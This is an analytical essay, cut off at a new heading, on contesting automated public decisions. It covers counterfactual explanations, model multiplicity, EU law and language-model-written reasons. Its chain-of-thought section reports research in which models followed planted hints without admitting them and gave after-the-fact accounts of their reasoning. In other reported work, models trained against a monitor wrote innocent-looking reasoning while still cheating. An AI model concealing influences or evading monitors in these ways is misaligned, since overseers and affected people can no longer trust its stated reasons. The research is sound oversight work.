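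In the benefits case, the move might have delayed the claimant's post, causing the late report. In that case, if the claimant had not moved, the report would have been on time and the score would have been 0.10, not 0.25. The model does give 0.25 when only M changes, but that is not the score the claimant would have received.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that independence is a sensible assumption when people check their records for mistakes. A clerk who enters the wrong date does not change the address by doing so. This defence works well for contesting a decision, but less well for advising someone what to do next.

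### Advice that expires

Advice about what to change is useful only if the change would still lead the model to a favourable result when the person comes back. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested this on four datasets, none of them from a public authority's decisions. They generated explanations for neural networks and checked them against 200 altered versions of each network, which had slightly different internal numbers, new training data or a new architecture.

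With Wachter and colleagues' method, an average of 52% to 68% of the explanations still worked after the model changed, depending on the dataset. Yet even the type of change that altered predictions most, retraining on resampled data, altered only 4.9% of predictions. The explanations were probably so fragile because the nearest successful file is usually just past the threshold, where a small shift in the model is enough to reverse the outcome.

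A method called RobX looks for files further from the threshold, and at least 99.4% of its explanations survived every type of change. But on a home-equity credit dataset, its explanations required changes more than twice as large as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Another method guarantees its advice only against small adjustments to the network. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its explanations survived such adjustments, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. An authority that buys a "robust" method therefore needs to ask which changes the supplier tested.

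Advice can also depend on which model the authority happened to choose. Equally accurate models often give different results for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for one change that works for a set of such models within a limit on the person's effort. There may be no such change, either because it would take too much effort or because no file satisfies every model. *ElliCE* (2026) has a similar aim for models that fit the data almost equally well.

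Advice on how to change a decision can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours applicants with a master's degree or frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches skills, but anyone can fake GitHub activity with a program. If many applicants do so, the activity stops indicating skill and an updated model gives it no weight.

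They tested this with a model of college grades in which the easiest features to change were effects of ability rather than causes of it. When the model was updated on data that came partly (one third) from people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate among those people fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall when the advice targeted only causes of good grades. The researchers deliberately made the misleading features easy to change, so the figure illustrates how badly such advice can fail but doesn't estimate the typical effect.

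The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose that of 400 claimants who moved, 300 reported late and 100 reported on time. If the model's estimates are accurate, 195 of the late group and 20 of the on-time group have undeclared income. All 300 then learn to report on time. The on-time group now has 400 people, and 215 of them, or 54%, have undeclared income. An updated model would put them all above the 0.50 threshold, including the 80 people who had always reported on time and have no undeclared income.

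König and colleagues recommend advising only actions that improve what the model is meant to predict. The benefits office would therefore tell claimants to declare all their income, but honest claimants already do, and the model has no feature that would record it. Recourse is therefore a poor fit for a system designed to detect concealment.

Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for people who have received advice, or promising them the better outcome if they follow the advice by a certain date. A benefits office could hardly promise to ignore new evidence about someone's income, but it could say when it will next update the model. It should also archive the model behind each decision so that, after an update, it can still answer questions about past suspensions.

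### Which errors a counterfactual explanation can reveal

Huang and Grote ask whether counterfactual explanations help people to contest decisions. Of the three kinds of error they consider, these explanations help most with discrimination. The statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to contest a decision. They argue that a person should be able to rely on such a statement even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

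Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after a personality test. A counterfactual explanation could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still need to show that his disorder caused the poor result and was not relevant to the work.

Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing every combination of changes to five yes-or-no characteristics takes 31 runs of the model, and testing ten characteristics takes 1,023. The tests can also miss discrimination through a substitute for one of these characteristics, such as a postcode.

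A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not apply. An explanation that mentions his diet helps only if he or an adviser knows how both the diet and the disorder affect iron levels. Similarly, a benefits claimant who moved because the council demolished their building could object that the move is not evidence of hidden income, but only if they knew the model had used it.

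Counterfactual explanations are least useful for mistakes in data or arithmetic. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank rejects a mortgage applicant because it has wrongly recorded her debts as too high relative to her income. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage, and she knew that hers was already lower, she would discover the mistake. But the bank might mention a different feature instead of the ratio. Showing her the recorded data is simpler and more reliable. A benefits office can do the same by printing the dates of the report and the move in its letter.

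A counterfactual explanation that looks suspicious may not show that the decision it explains was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such an explanation, combined with an intuition about how similar people should fare, reveals only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

### Letting people ask their own questions

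Huang and Grote propose letting affected people choose a limited number of changes to test. A claimant could ask what the model would have done with a different nationality, an earlier report or an older address. This would make it harder for the authority to select convenient explanations, and would let people use what they know about their own lives. Because many would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest case workers with legal, technical and subject knowledge to help them.

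The limit on queries protects other people's privacy and the secrecy of the model, since someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. For the benefits model, three queries would complete the table of scores. One person with ten queries would learn little about a model with hundreds of features, but claimants could pool their answers.

Gaming is a serious objection only to queries about features that are easy to manipulate, such as late reporting. Learning that the model penalises a nationality helps a cheat much less and is far more useful for contesting the decision. An authority could therefore answer queries about protected characteristics freely and limit those about easily manipulated features. It could also test every combination of protected characteristics itself, under an outside auditor's supervision, so that claimants need not use their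 queries on them.

Each query costs almost nothing to run, so most of the expense would be paying the case workers. Huang and Grote also worry that well-off people would be better at exploiting what they learn, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. An hour of an adviser's time seems reasonable when someone has lost the income they live on, but much less reasonable for a routine check that leaves payments in place.

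## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A claimant with an adviser and plenty of queries could learn exactly how the benefits model behaves and still be unable to show that the suspension was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why and ask what evidence would be enough. They judge a decision by the authority's own aims and the risk of error it has chosen to accept, so the claimant has to show that the office should change the decision by those standards.

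### What it means for a decision to be wrong

The office wants to suspend people who have undeclared income, but it can only estimate who they are. The table lists several things that can go wrong as a result, from most to least serious.

| What is wrong | Example | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges the facts about the person | The office suspends someone who declared everything | normative contestability |
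| The decision misjudges what the recorded features warrant | The model gives claimants with both facts 65%, but the true figure is 45% | epistemic contestability |
| A decision about someone similar misjudges what their features warrant | The office is right about this claimant but should also have suspended a neighbour who reported late and had not moved | somewhere contestability |
| An estimate for someone similar is inaccurate | The model gives that neighbour 25%, but the true figure is 30% | somewhere inaccuracy |

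A decision can be wrong about the person and still be justified by the features. If 65% of claimants with both facts really have undeclared income, the office follows its own rule even when it suspends an honest claimant. If the true figure is 45%, it breaks that rule by suspending anyone in the group, even someone who is hiding income. An error about the neighbour is not a reason to restore this claimant's payments.

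### What a surprising explanation proves

An explanation may seem to expose a mistake because it conflicts with common sense. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a model trained on a German credit dataset refused an applicant but would have accepted them if they had asked to borrow 1,382 instead of 1,344. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one person, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. The model was a decision tree that the researchers had deliberately let grow too complex. Its accuracy was 68%, and approving everyone would have been more accurate, since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks.

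Even so, neither explanation shows that this applicant should have got the loan. If two similar applicants deserve the same answer and get different ones, one answer is wrong, but it may be the acceptance. Consider a slightly adapted version of the researchers' counterexample, in which a lender means to accept applicants whose probability of repayment is above 0.50. Its model uses one feature, which runs from 0 to 1 and happens to equal the true probability, but the model wrongly doubles values below 0.50. An applicant at 0.20 therefore scores 0.40 and is refused. According to the counterfactual explanation, someone at 0.26 would have scored 0.52 and got a loan. The applicant is right that the two cases deserve the same answer, but both should be refused because their true probabilities are below 0.50.

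LIME proves even less, because a negative weight on a feature that should raise the score shows only that some nearby estimate is wrong, provided that LIME's formula fits the model closely enough. That error may not affect any decision. In the counterexample, the model's score falls as the true probability rises above 0.50. LIME would show this for an applicant at 0.60, but the lender is right to accept that applicant and everyone within 0.1 of them.

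*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed explaining a result with a short rule instead of weights. An anchor is a set of facts that almost guarantees the result, whatever the other features are. The method starts with an empty rule and adds one fact at a time. It tests each candidate rule by generating variants of the person's file that keep the facts in the rule and measuring what share of them get the same result. It stops when this share, the rule's precision, is very likely to be above a set threshold, which was 95% in the paper. In the user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour in new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations.

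Suppose the benefits office draws its variants from the claimants it has investigated, of whom 80% reported late and 30% had moved. The rule "recently moved" then has a precision of 80%, and "reported late" has a precision of only 30%. The anchor is "reported late and recently moved", which has a precision of 100%. If the office required a precision of only 75%, the explanation would mention only the move.

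An anchor can conflict with a rule people know to be sound, such as "anyone whose bank statements match their declaration should keep their payments". Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the two rules overlap enough, the model decides some nearby case wrongly. They could also have concluded that the suspension itself was wrong if the office's decision contradicts a sound rule that covers the claimant. But the claimant can show this from the rule and the decision, without the anchor.

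All these results assume that the intuition is correct, and a conflict with a mistaken intuition does not show that the decision was wrong. A lender may properly refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old, and very high incomes sometimes go with irregular earnings.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) is more favourable to explanations. It argues that people need an explanation to contest a decision, but doubts that a counterfactual one gives them enough for court. The two views are compatible. An odd explanation might persuade an office to open a review, which is the lower standard that Huang and Grote set, but it cannot settle the outcome because most models make errors somewhere.

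### Disagreement among equally good models

Equally good models can disagree in their predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. This disagreement arises partly from developers' choices of model type, settings such as learning speed, and random seed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it can be a reason to reverse a decision. They count models as equally good if the same selection process produced them from the same data, whereas most researchers require only similar accuracy.

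Suppose the office trains ten such models, including the one it uses. Seven would suspend the claimant and three would not. The features warrant only one of these outcomes. If they warrant suspension, three models are wrong about this claimant, and if they warrant payment, seven are. At least three in ten are therefore wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the probability of error is

min(7/10, 3/10) = 0.3

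This assumes that the recorded features are correct. It also assumes that the office's model is in effect a random draw from the same process as the rival models, and that the office has no good reason to think its model is better than the others. The office must also pick the rival models at random, without looking at the claimant's file, because otherwise either side could search for models that support its case.

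Ten models give only a rough estimate, and on average it is too low. If half of all the models the process could produce would continue a claimant's payments, sets of ten would give an average bound of 0.38 instead of 0.50. A single set can also give an estimate that is too high. When three models in ten would continue the payments, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such models that would do so runs from about 7% to 65%.

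How the models are trained can matter more than how many there are. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same formula and call the result a conflict ratio. They tested it on artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict. Ten thousand models trained on identical data missed much of the disagreement, while 200 models trained on random resamples of the data came close to the true amount. An office that only changes the random seed between training runs will probably underestimate how much its models can disagree.

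The figure of 0.3 describes the process that produced the office's model, not a 30% chance that this suspension is wrong. If the features warrant suspension, the office's model is right and the 0.3 reflects the mistakes of three models that the office never used. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether an equally valid model could have given a different prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. If all ten models had learned the same mistake from the office's old files, they would agree on the wrong prediction and the bound would be zero.

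The bound is also a weak ground for reversal. It never exceeds 0.5, so it cannot by itself show that a decision was more likely wrong than right. It would still be 0.3 if only three models supported the suspension and seven opposed it, although the claimant would then have a much better argument. It does show that the office cannot say its data left only one reasonable answer.

### Correcting the file and adding to it

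A claimant can argue more simply that the data were wrong. If the claimant proves that the income report arrived on time, the score falls to 0.20 and the payments should resume. Freiesleben and colleagues assume here that the model draws the right conclusion from the features it is given. An office can hardly deny this without abandoning the model it used. The researchers recommend that authorities disclose the data and allow a limited number of queries so that claimants can make such challenges.

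The claimant may instead have evidence about something the model did not use. Suppose both recorded facts are correct, but an employer's letter shows that the claimant declared all their income. The researchers call this overruling evidence. With it, the claimant can accept that the features alone warranted suspension and still show that the features and the letter together do not. The researchers rely on the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

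An employer can vouch only for the wages it paid, so a real letter would usually change the probability of undeclared income without proving it or ruling it out. Of 100 claimants with both facts, 65 have undeclared income. Suppose 28 of the 35 honest claimants could produce such a letter, but so could 12 of the 65, whose hidden income comes from elsewhere. Of the 40 people with letters, 12 have undeclared income. That is 30%, which is below the threshold, so the office should resume payments.

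Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that, with accurate probabilities, extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true at a threshold of 0.50, but at 0.70, where the office treats wrongly stopping a payment as worse than wrongly continuing one, extra evidence can increase the number of mistakes. The result still holds at 0.70 if each mistake is weighted by its seriousness.

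In practice, the office has no model for estimating how much a letter is worth as evidence. The claimant has to explain why the letter matters, and the two sides negotiate. The researchers think an authority should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or its prediction about the person is very uncertain. Some honest claimants will have no such evidence, so this route cannot help them.

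### Whether the office can defend its model

The argument from multiplicity fails if the office has good reason to think its model is better than the rivals, such as greater accuracy on new files. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), if the data show that one model has a lower expected squared error than another, the other cannot be giving everyone's true probability. But the better model may not be giving it either. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) adds that small differences in training error do not justify ruling out competing models, so an office whose model leads by half a percentage point has a poor defence.

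The office may also have chosen its model because officials can read it, or because its error rates are similar for men and women. These are good reasons to use a model, but they are not evidence that the model is right about this claimant.

Large disagreements between models may even be evidence against the office. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) shows that when two models disagree substantially, developers can use the data to improve them until they give similar probabilities to almost everyone. A claimant could argue that the office stopped improving its models too early. But the method needs large enough groups of similar cases, and the small differences that remain still matter to someone who scores 0.49 on one model and 0.51 on the other.

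### Disagreement near the threshold

Some people will score close to any threshold, and different models will put them on different sides of it. Suppose the ten models give a claimant scores between 0.47 and 0.53. All ten put the chance of undeclared income at about even, yet the bound could be as high as 0.5. If that were enough for reversal, nearly everyone just above the threshold would have their decision reversed, which would in effect raise the office's threshold.

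If the scores run from 0.15 to 0.90, however, the models disagree about what the features mean for this claimant, and the office has little basis for relying on any of them. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise both situations, but their bound does not distinguish them. An office should therefore disclose the range of scores as well as the number of models on each side. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes this range among other measures and notes that disagreement may indicate an inherently difficult case.

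Studies find widely different amounts of disagreement between models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained 78 similarly accurate models on prison records and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of these people, and most of the disagreement was near the threshold. Frohnapfel and colleagues examined more than two million simple decision trees for the COMPAS data on American defendants. For about 52% of the defendants, at least one tree contradicted the others.

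These results depend partly on which models count as equally good. Singh and Castillo kept only models within one percentage point of the best on their measure of error. They also required that adverse facts never lower a score and that error rates be similar across groups. In some of their other experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. An office accused of arbitrariness will prefer the stricter definition, while a claimant will prefer the looser one.

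Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, to give them the benefit of the doubt. Compared with single models of the same kind, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%. It also raised the share of reoffenders that the system missed from 17.0% to 31.1%, which they acknowledge is worse for public safety. At the benefits office, a low score from one model out of ten would be enough to keep the payments going. Adding models could only make the rule more lenient, because another score can lower the minimum but never raise it.

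Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight of disputed cases instead of automatic reversal. That suits the benefits office better, because an official can check the claimant's bank statements before the payments stop. If an official already makes the decision, it is less clear how much disagreement among models matters. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research generally did not test whether such differences affect people's decisions.

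### Accurate decisions that are unlawful

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the authority's aims and to its threshold. They acknowledge that a decision warranted by the data can still be unjust, because the data may reflect discrimination. Leaving these challenges out matters more for a public authority than for a private lender, because legislation sets the authority's aims and limits its powers. Under the invented Benefits Act, a court can ask whether a late report and a house move are reasonable grounds for doubt, and whether the office may use a threshold that leads it to suspend 35 honest people in every 100. The claimant could win on either point without proving that they declared all their income.

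Anchors, like counterfactual explanations, can also help to show discrimination. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a model of reoffending by released prisoners. One rule for predicting a new arrest included being male, black and unmarried. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. The rule shows that the model relied on race and sex, although it might be accurate and does not show that any prediction was wrong. Where the law forbids such reliance, the affected person does not have to prove that they would have avoided another arrest.

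### Whether the GDPR gives a right to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have rights to all these kinds of evidence. They derive a right to submit further evidence, such as the employer's letter, from the right to express a view in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. They interpret the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision, including queries to the model and how much the outputs of rival models differ. They also cite Recital 71, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Without such evidence, they argue, the right to contest a decision could become meaningless. They question whether an authority that finds this evidence too expensive to provide should automate the decision at all.

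The claim to the recorded data is the strongest and does not depend on this argument. Articles 15 and 16 give people the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected, whether or not a computer made the decision. The right to submit a letter is less secure for a benefits claimant, because Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by statute. Even if another law gives the claimant that right, the office only has to consider the letter, not accept it.

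A right to query the model is harder to establish. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice suggested that an organisation could explain how different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that the affected person may choose which data to change.

The claim to information about rival models is the weakest. Recital 71 is not binding, and a duty to use sound statistics does not include a duty to show people the results. The Court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to the person's data, and the office did not use the other nine models to decide the case. An office that had trained only one model would have nothing to disclose unless the law also required it to train more.

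Frohnapfel and colleagues rely instead on Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV of the AI Act, which require developers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for "specific persons". They propose that developers give deployers a tool for calculating each affected person's conflict ratio, though they accept that using it would go beyond deployers' current duties. The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could argue that accuracy figures by age or sex are enough. The developers' reporting duties apply to systems listed in Annex III only from December 2027. Developers must also report only to regulators and deployers, so a claimant would still have to get the figure from the office.

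## Explanations written by language models

The benefits model produces a number, and the office can test how changing a fact would change it. A language model can do much more of the work. It can read the bank statements and the employer's letter that the claimant sends in reply, recommend that the office keep the payments suspended, and draft a letter giving reasons. Nothing guarantees that those reasons describe what led to the recommendation. A feature attribution can mislead too, but an expert can recalculate it, and there is no formula for recalculating the reasons in the letter.

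### What authorities use them for

The UK Home Office uses two language-model tools for asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search tool went into full use in July 2025. In *Asylum*, Home Office minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that the summarisation tool became operational in April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

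According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the summaries saved officials 23 minutes per case in trials and did not appear to affect the quality of decisions. But specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trials therefore did not show what happens when a bad summary reaches an official. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

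Neither tool recommends an outcome, but a summary that omits a threat or a date can still change the decision. In a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, lawyers stress that both tools give the official new text to consider rather than simply indexing the evidence. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office has said it will not tell applicants that it used AI, so they may never learn of an omission.

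Nevada's employment department has gone further with a Google tool for unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee, called a referee, still hears the evidence. The tool then reviews the hearing record and documents, checks state law and writes a ruling in about five minutes for the referee to approve. The department was about to introduce it in March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents, though the department's director said staff had fixed both problems.

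Google's contract required the tool to reach decisions that state workers judged correct in 90% of cases, so it could meet the standard and still get one ruling in ten wrong before review. The standard also seems to measure outcomes, so a ruling with the right result could pass even if its grounds were poor. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, describes the output more modestly, as summaries and recommendations, and says that referees keep full authority.

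Canada's immigration department refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence in February 2026. Adé is a health scientist at McMaster University, but the refusal letter listed her job duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. A note at the bottom disclosed that generative AI had supported the processing. According to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), her lawyer believes the AI invented the duties. The department replied that an officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it, then reopened the file at the lawyer's request. The duties might have come from another applicant's file, but in either case nobody had compared them carefully with hers.

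Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 that limit how judges may use generative AI, according to *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026).

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may have helped to produce the answer, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that nobody should assume without further checks that the steps record how the model reached it. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant factors.

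The main difficulty is that a language model processes many patterns at once, while a written argument follows a single line. To find the square root of 144, a model might use both the fact that 12 × 12 = 144 and patterns from similar problems in its training. If researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the written reasoning, the model may still answer 12, in which case the answer did not depend on that step, even though the step was correct. Researchers can test a chain of thought by deleting steps or inserting mistakes into them, though the results vary considerably from task to task.

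In another test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. A model that switched 40 times and mentioned the hint in 10 of those cases would score 25%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, as Barez and colleagues report. In one case, the prompt included a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote several steps of spurious arithmetic that ended at 4. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily more faithful.

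*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 runs with a written hint, and they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

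| What the hint told the model | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

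The first two hints most resemble what a benefits file may contain, such as an earlier refusal or a note from a manager who suspects fraud. The models' reasoning also left out these two hints most often.

These percentages are less exact than they look. A different method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser classifier and updates to the model may explain the difference. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the model may have switched some answers by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. That matters most for the first row, where the model switched its answer in only 11% of runs with the hint.

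Where the models mentioned the hints matters more for refusal letters. In a rougher keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An office that stores only the finished draft of a letter could therefore lose the best evidence of what influenced it.

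Even the reasoning that a model writes before its answer is becoming a less complete record of how it reached that answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) links this ability to improvements in the first stage of training.

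### Justifications requested afterwards

An official might instead ask the model to justify a recommendation it has already made. The justification could still be accurate, but it cannot have helped to produce the recommendation because it was written afterwards.

In one example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced which internal computations contributed to the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined several methods, one of which used a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the school method would have worked, but the explanation left out the stored patterns.

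Researchers can use other internal measurements to test when a model settles on an answer. A probe is a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity. If it can predict the answer early in the reasoning, the later steps probably didn't affect it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research from the same year that found that models settled on their answers early and kept writing reasoning. Researchers can also replace part of the internal activity with activity from another run and see whether the answer changes.

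These measurements come closest to what the model computed, but an authority could rarely use them for an individual decision. They require a lot of computing, even experts can find them hard to interpret, and they may not work well on larger models. An office that rents a model from a supplier usually cannot see its internal activity. A mismatch in simple addition also does not show how a model weighs a claimant's bank statements.

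If the justification names a decisive fact, the office can, with less work, run the same counterfactual check as for the 0.65 score. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the office has to run the model many times with and without the fact.

### Whether an incomplete account is a false one

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test counts omissions as falsehoods, even though any short account of a huge computation has to leave things out. They found that many of the chains of thought that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Letting the models generate more text also greatly increased how often they mentioned the cues, to as much as 90%.

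This is a good reason not to call a model deceptive based on one test, but it is a weaker defence for a public authority. The hints in these tests had apparently changed the answer, and a claimant needs to know about a fact that changed the outcome. A decision letter can leave out thousands of minor influences, but it must mention a manager's note that turned an approval into a refusal.

Written reasoning may also be more faithful on harder tasks, where a model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite research in which AI agents' written reasoning revealed that they were cheating. But when researchers trained models to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to cheat. A supplier might cause the same problem by training its model to produce reasoning that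 reviewers approve of.

### Checking the reasons themselves

Lawyers could reply that this research addresses the wrong question. A refusal letter has to state true facts and apply the law correctly, and a reader can check both without knowing what produced the text. Adé, for example, could tell without access to a language model that the duties in the letter were not hers.

*Horvath v. Canada*, a November 2026 decision of Canada's Federal Court, shows how well such a check can work. A refugee tribunal had removed a man's protected status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. The central question was whether harassment is a serious crime under the Refugee Convention. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts consistently treat it as one. Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation did not appear in any of the court's decisions and sent the case back. Mach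 (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that the judge could not tell where the quotation came from and did not need to know.

The invented quotation probably came from a person, although people now expect this kind of mistake from a language model. The man's own lawyer blamed carelessness, and the tribunal's parent body tells its members not to use AI when deciding cases or writing decisions.

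People also give untrue accounts of their own reasoning without realising it. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None of them gave its position as the reason, and almost all denied that position had influenced them when asked. Barez and colleagues describe a similar result for language models. When researchers arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same place, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the answer in that place for new questions too, but their explanations never mentioned it.

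Checking a letter against the file and the law can find errors in what the letter states but not an influence it omits, whether an official or a model wrote it. If a model recommends refusal more often for people with foreign names and cites a genuine late report each time, every letter will pass this check. The model could affect every claimant, whereas an official with the same bias would affect only their own cases. However, the office can test the model by changing the name and running it again, which it cannot do with an official who remembers the case.

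### A generated refusal letter

Suppose the claimant from the benefits example sends in bank statements and asks the office to restore the payments. A language model reads the file, recommends refusal and drafts this letter, which an official signs.

> We have refused your request to restore your payments. Your September income report arrived on 9 October, two days late. Your bank statements show a payment of £400 on 14 September that you did not declare. Under section 14 of the Benefits Act, this gives us reasonable grounds to doubt your declaration. We gave most weight to the £400 payment. Your recent move did not affect our assessment. An official considered all your evidence before making this decision.

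| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The report was two days late | Reporting system and the deadline |
| The claimant received £400 and did not declare it | Bank statement and income declaration |
| The payment gives reasonable grounds for doubt | The Act, and evidence of what the payment was for |
| The payment had the most weight | Rerun the model without it, and ask the official |
| The move had no effect | Rerun the model without it, and ask the official |
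| An official considered all the evidence | The official's notes and records of which files they opened |

The claimant can check the first two statements at home and argue about the third. The £400 may not be income if it came from a friend repaying a loan or from the sale of a sofa before the move. If the letter is wrong on any of these points, the claimant can challenge it without knowing anything about the model.

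The statements about weight can't be checked against the file, because "we" could refer to the model, the official or both, and nothing in the file shows what influenced either of them. Suppose the office runs the model 100 times on the original file and it recommends refusal 80 times. Without the £400 payment, it recommends refusal 76 times. With the payment restored and all signs of the move removed, it recommends refusal 45 times. The drop of four could easily be chance, unlike the drop of 35. Both statements about weight are therefore false as descriptions of the model.

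The refusal might still be lawful. The payment is real, and an official who examined the statements could have decided that it alone justified refusal. If so, the letter should attribute that judgement to the official. The judgement must also predate the decision, because courts distrust grounds that an authority adds later. If the official only approved the draft, the last sentence of the letter is also untrue.

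Even if the official examined the payment, the model may have treated people unequally. It would have been much less likely to recommend refusal for another claimant who had the same £400 payment but had not moved, and perhaps no official would have looked at that payment. Neither claimant could discover this from their letter, but the office could do so by comparing recommendations across many files or by running the test above.

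To test whether the move affected the model's output, the office has to remove it from the file and also change the address on the bank statements and the employer's letter, or the model may still detect it. The office must then rerun the same version of the model with the same instructions, which may be impossible if the supplier has since updated the model. It should therefore store the instructions, the file as the model received it, every draft, and the preliminary reasoning if the supplier provides it. It should also require the supplier to keep the old version available until the time for appeals has passed. If the office cannot rerun the model, it should delete any sentence about what the model gave weight to.

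## What officials and affected people do with explanations

An official who signs a decision letter takes responsibility for it on the authority's behalf, even if a model recommended the outcome and wrote the draft. Under English law, the official must have enough information to decide rationally, but does not need to know how the model works.

### What an official has to find out

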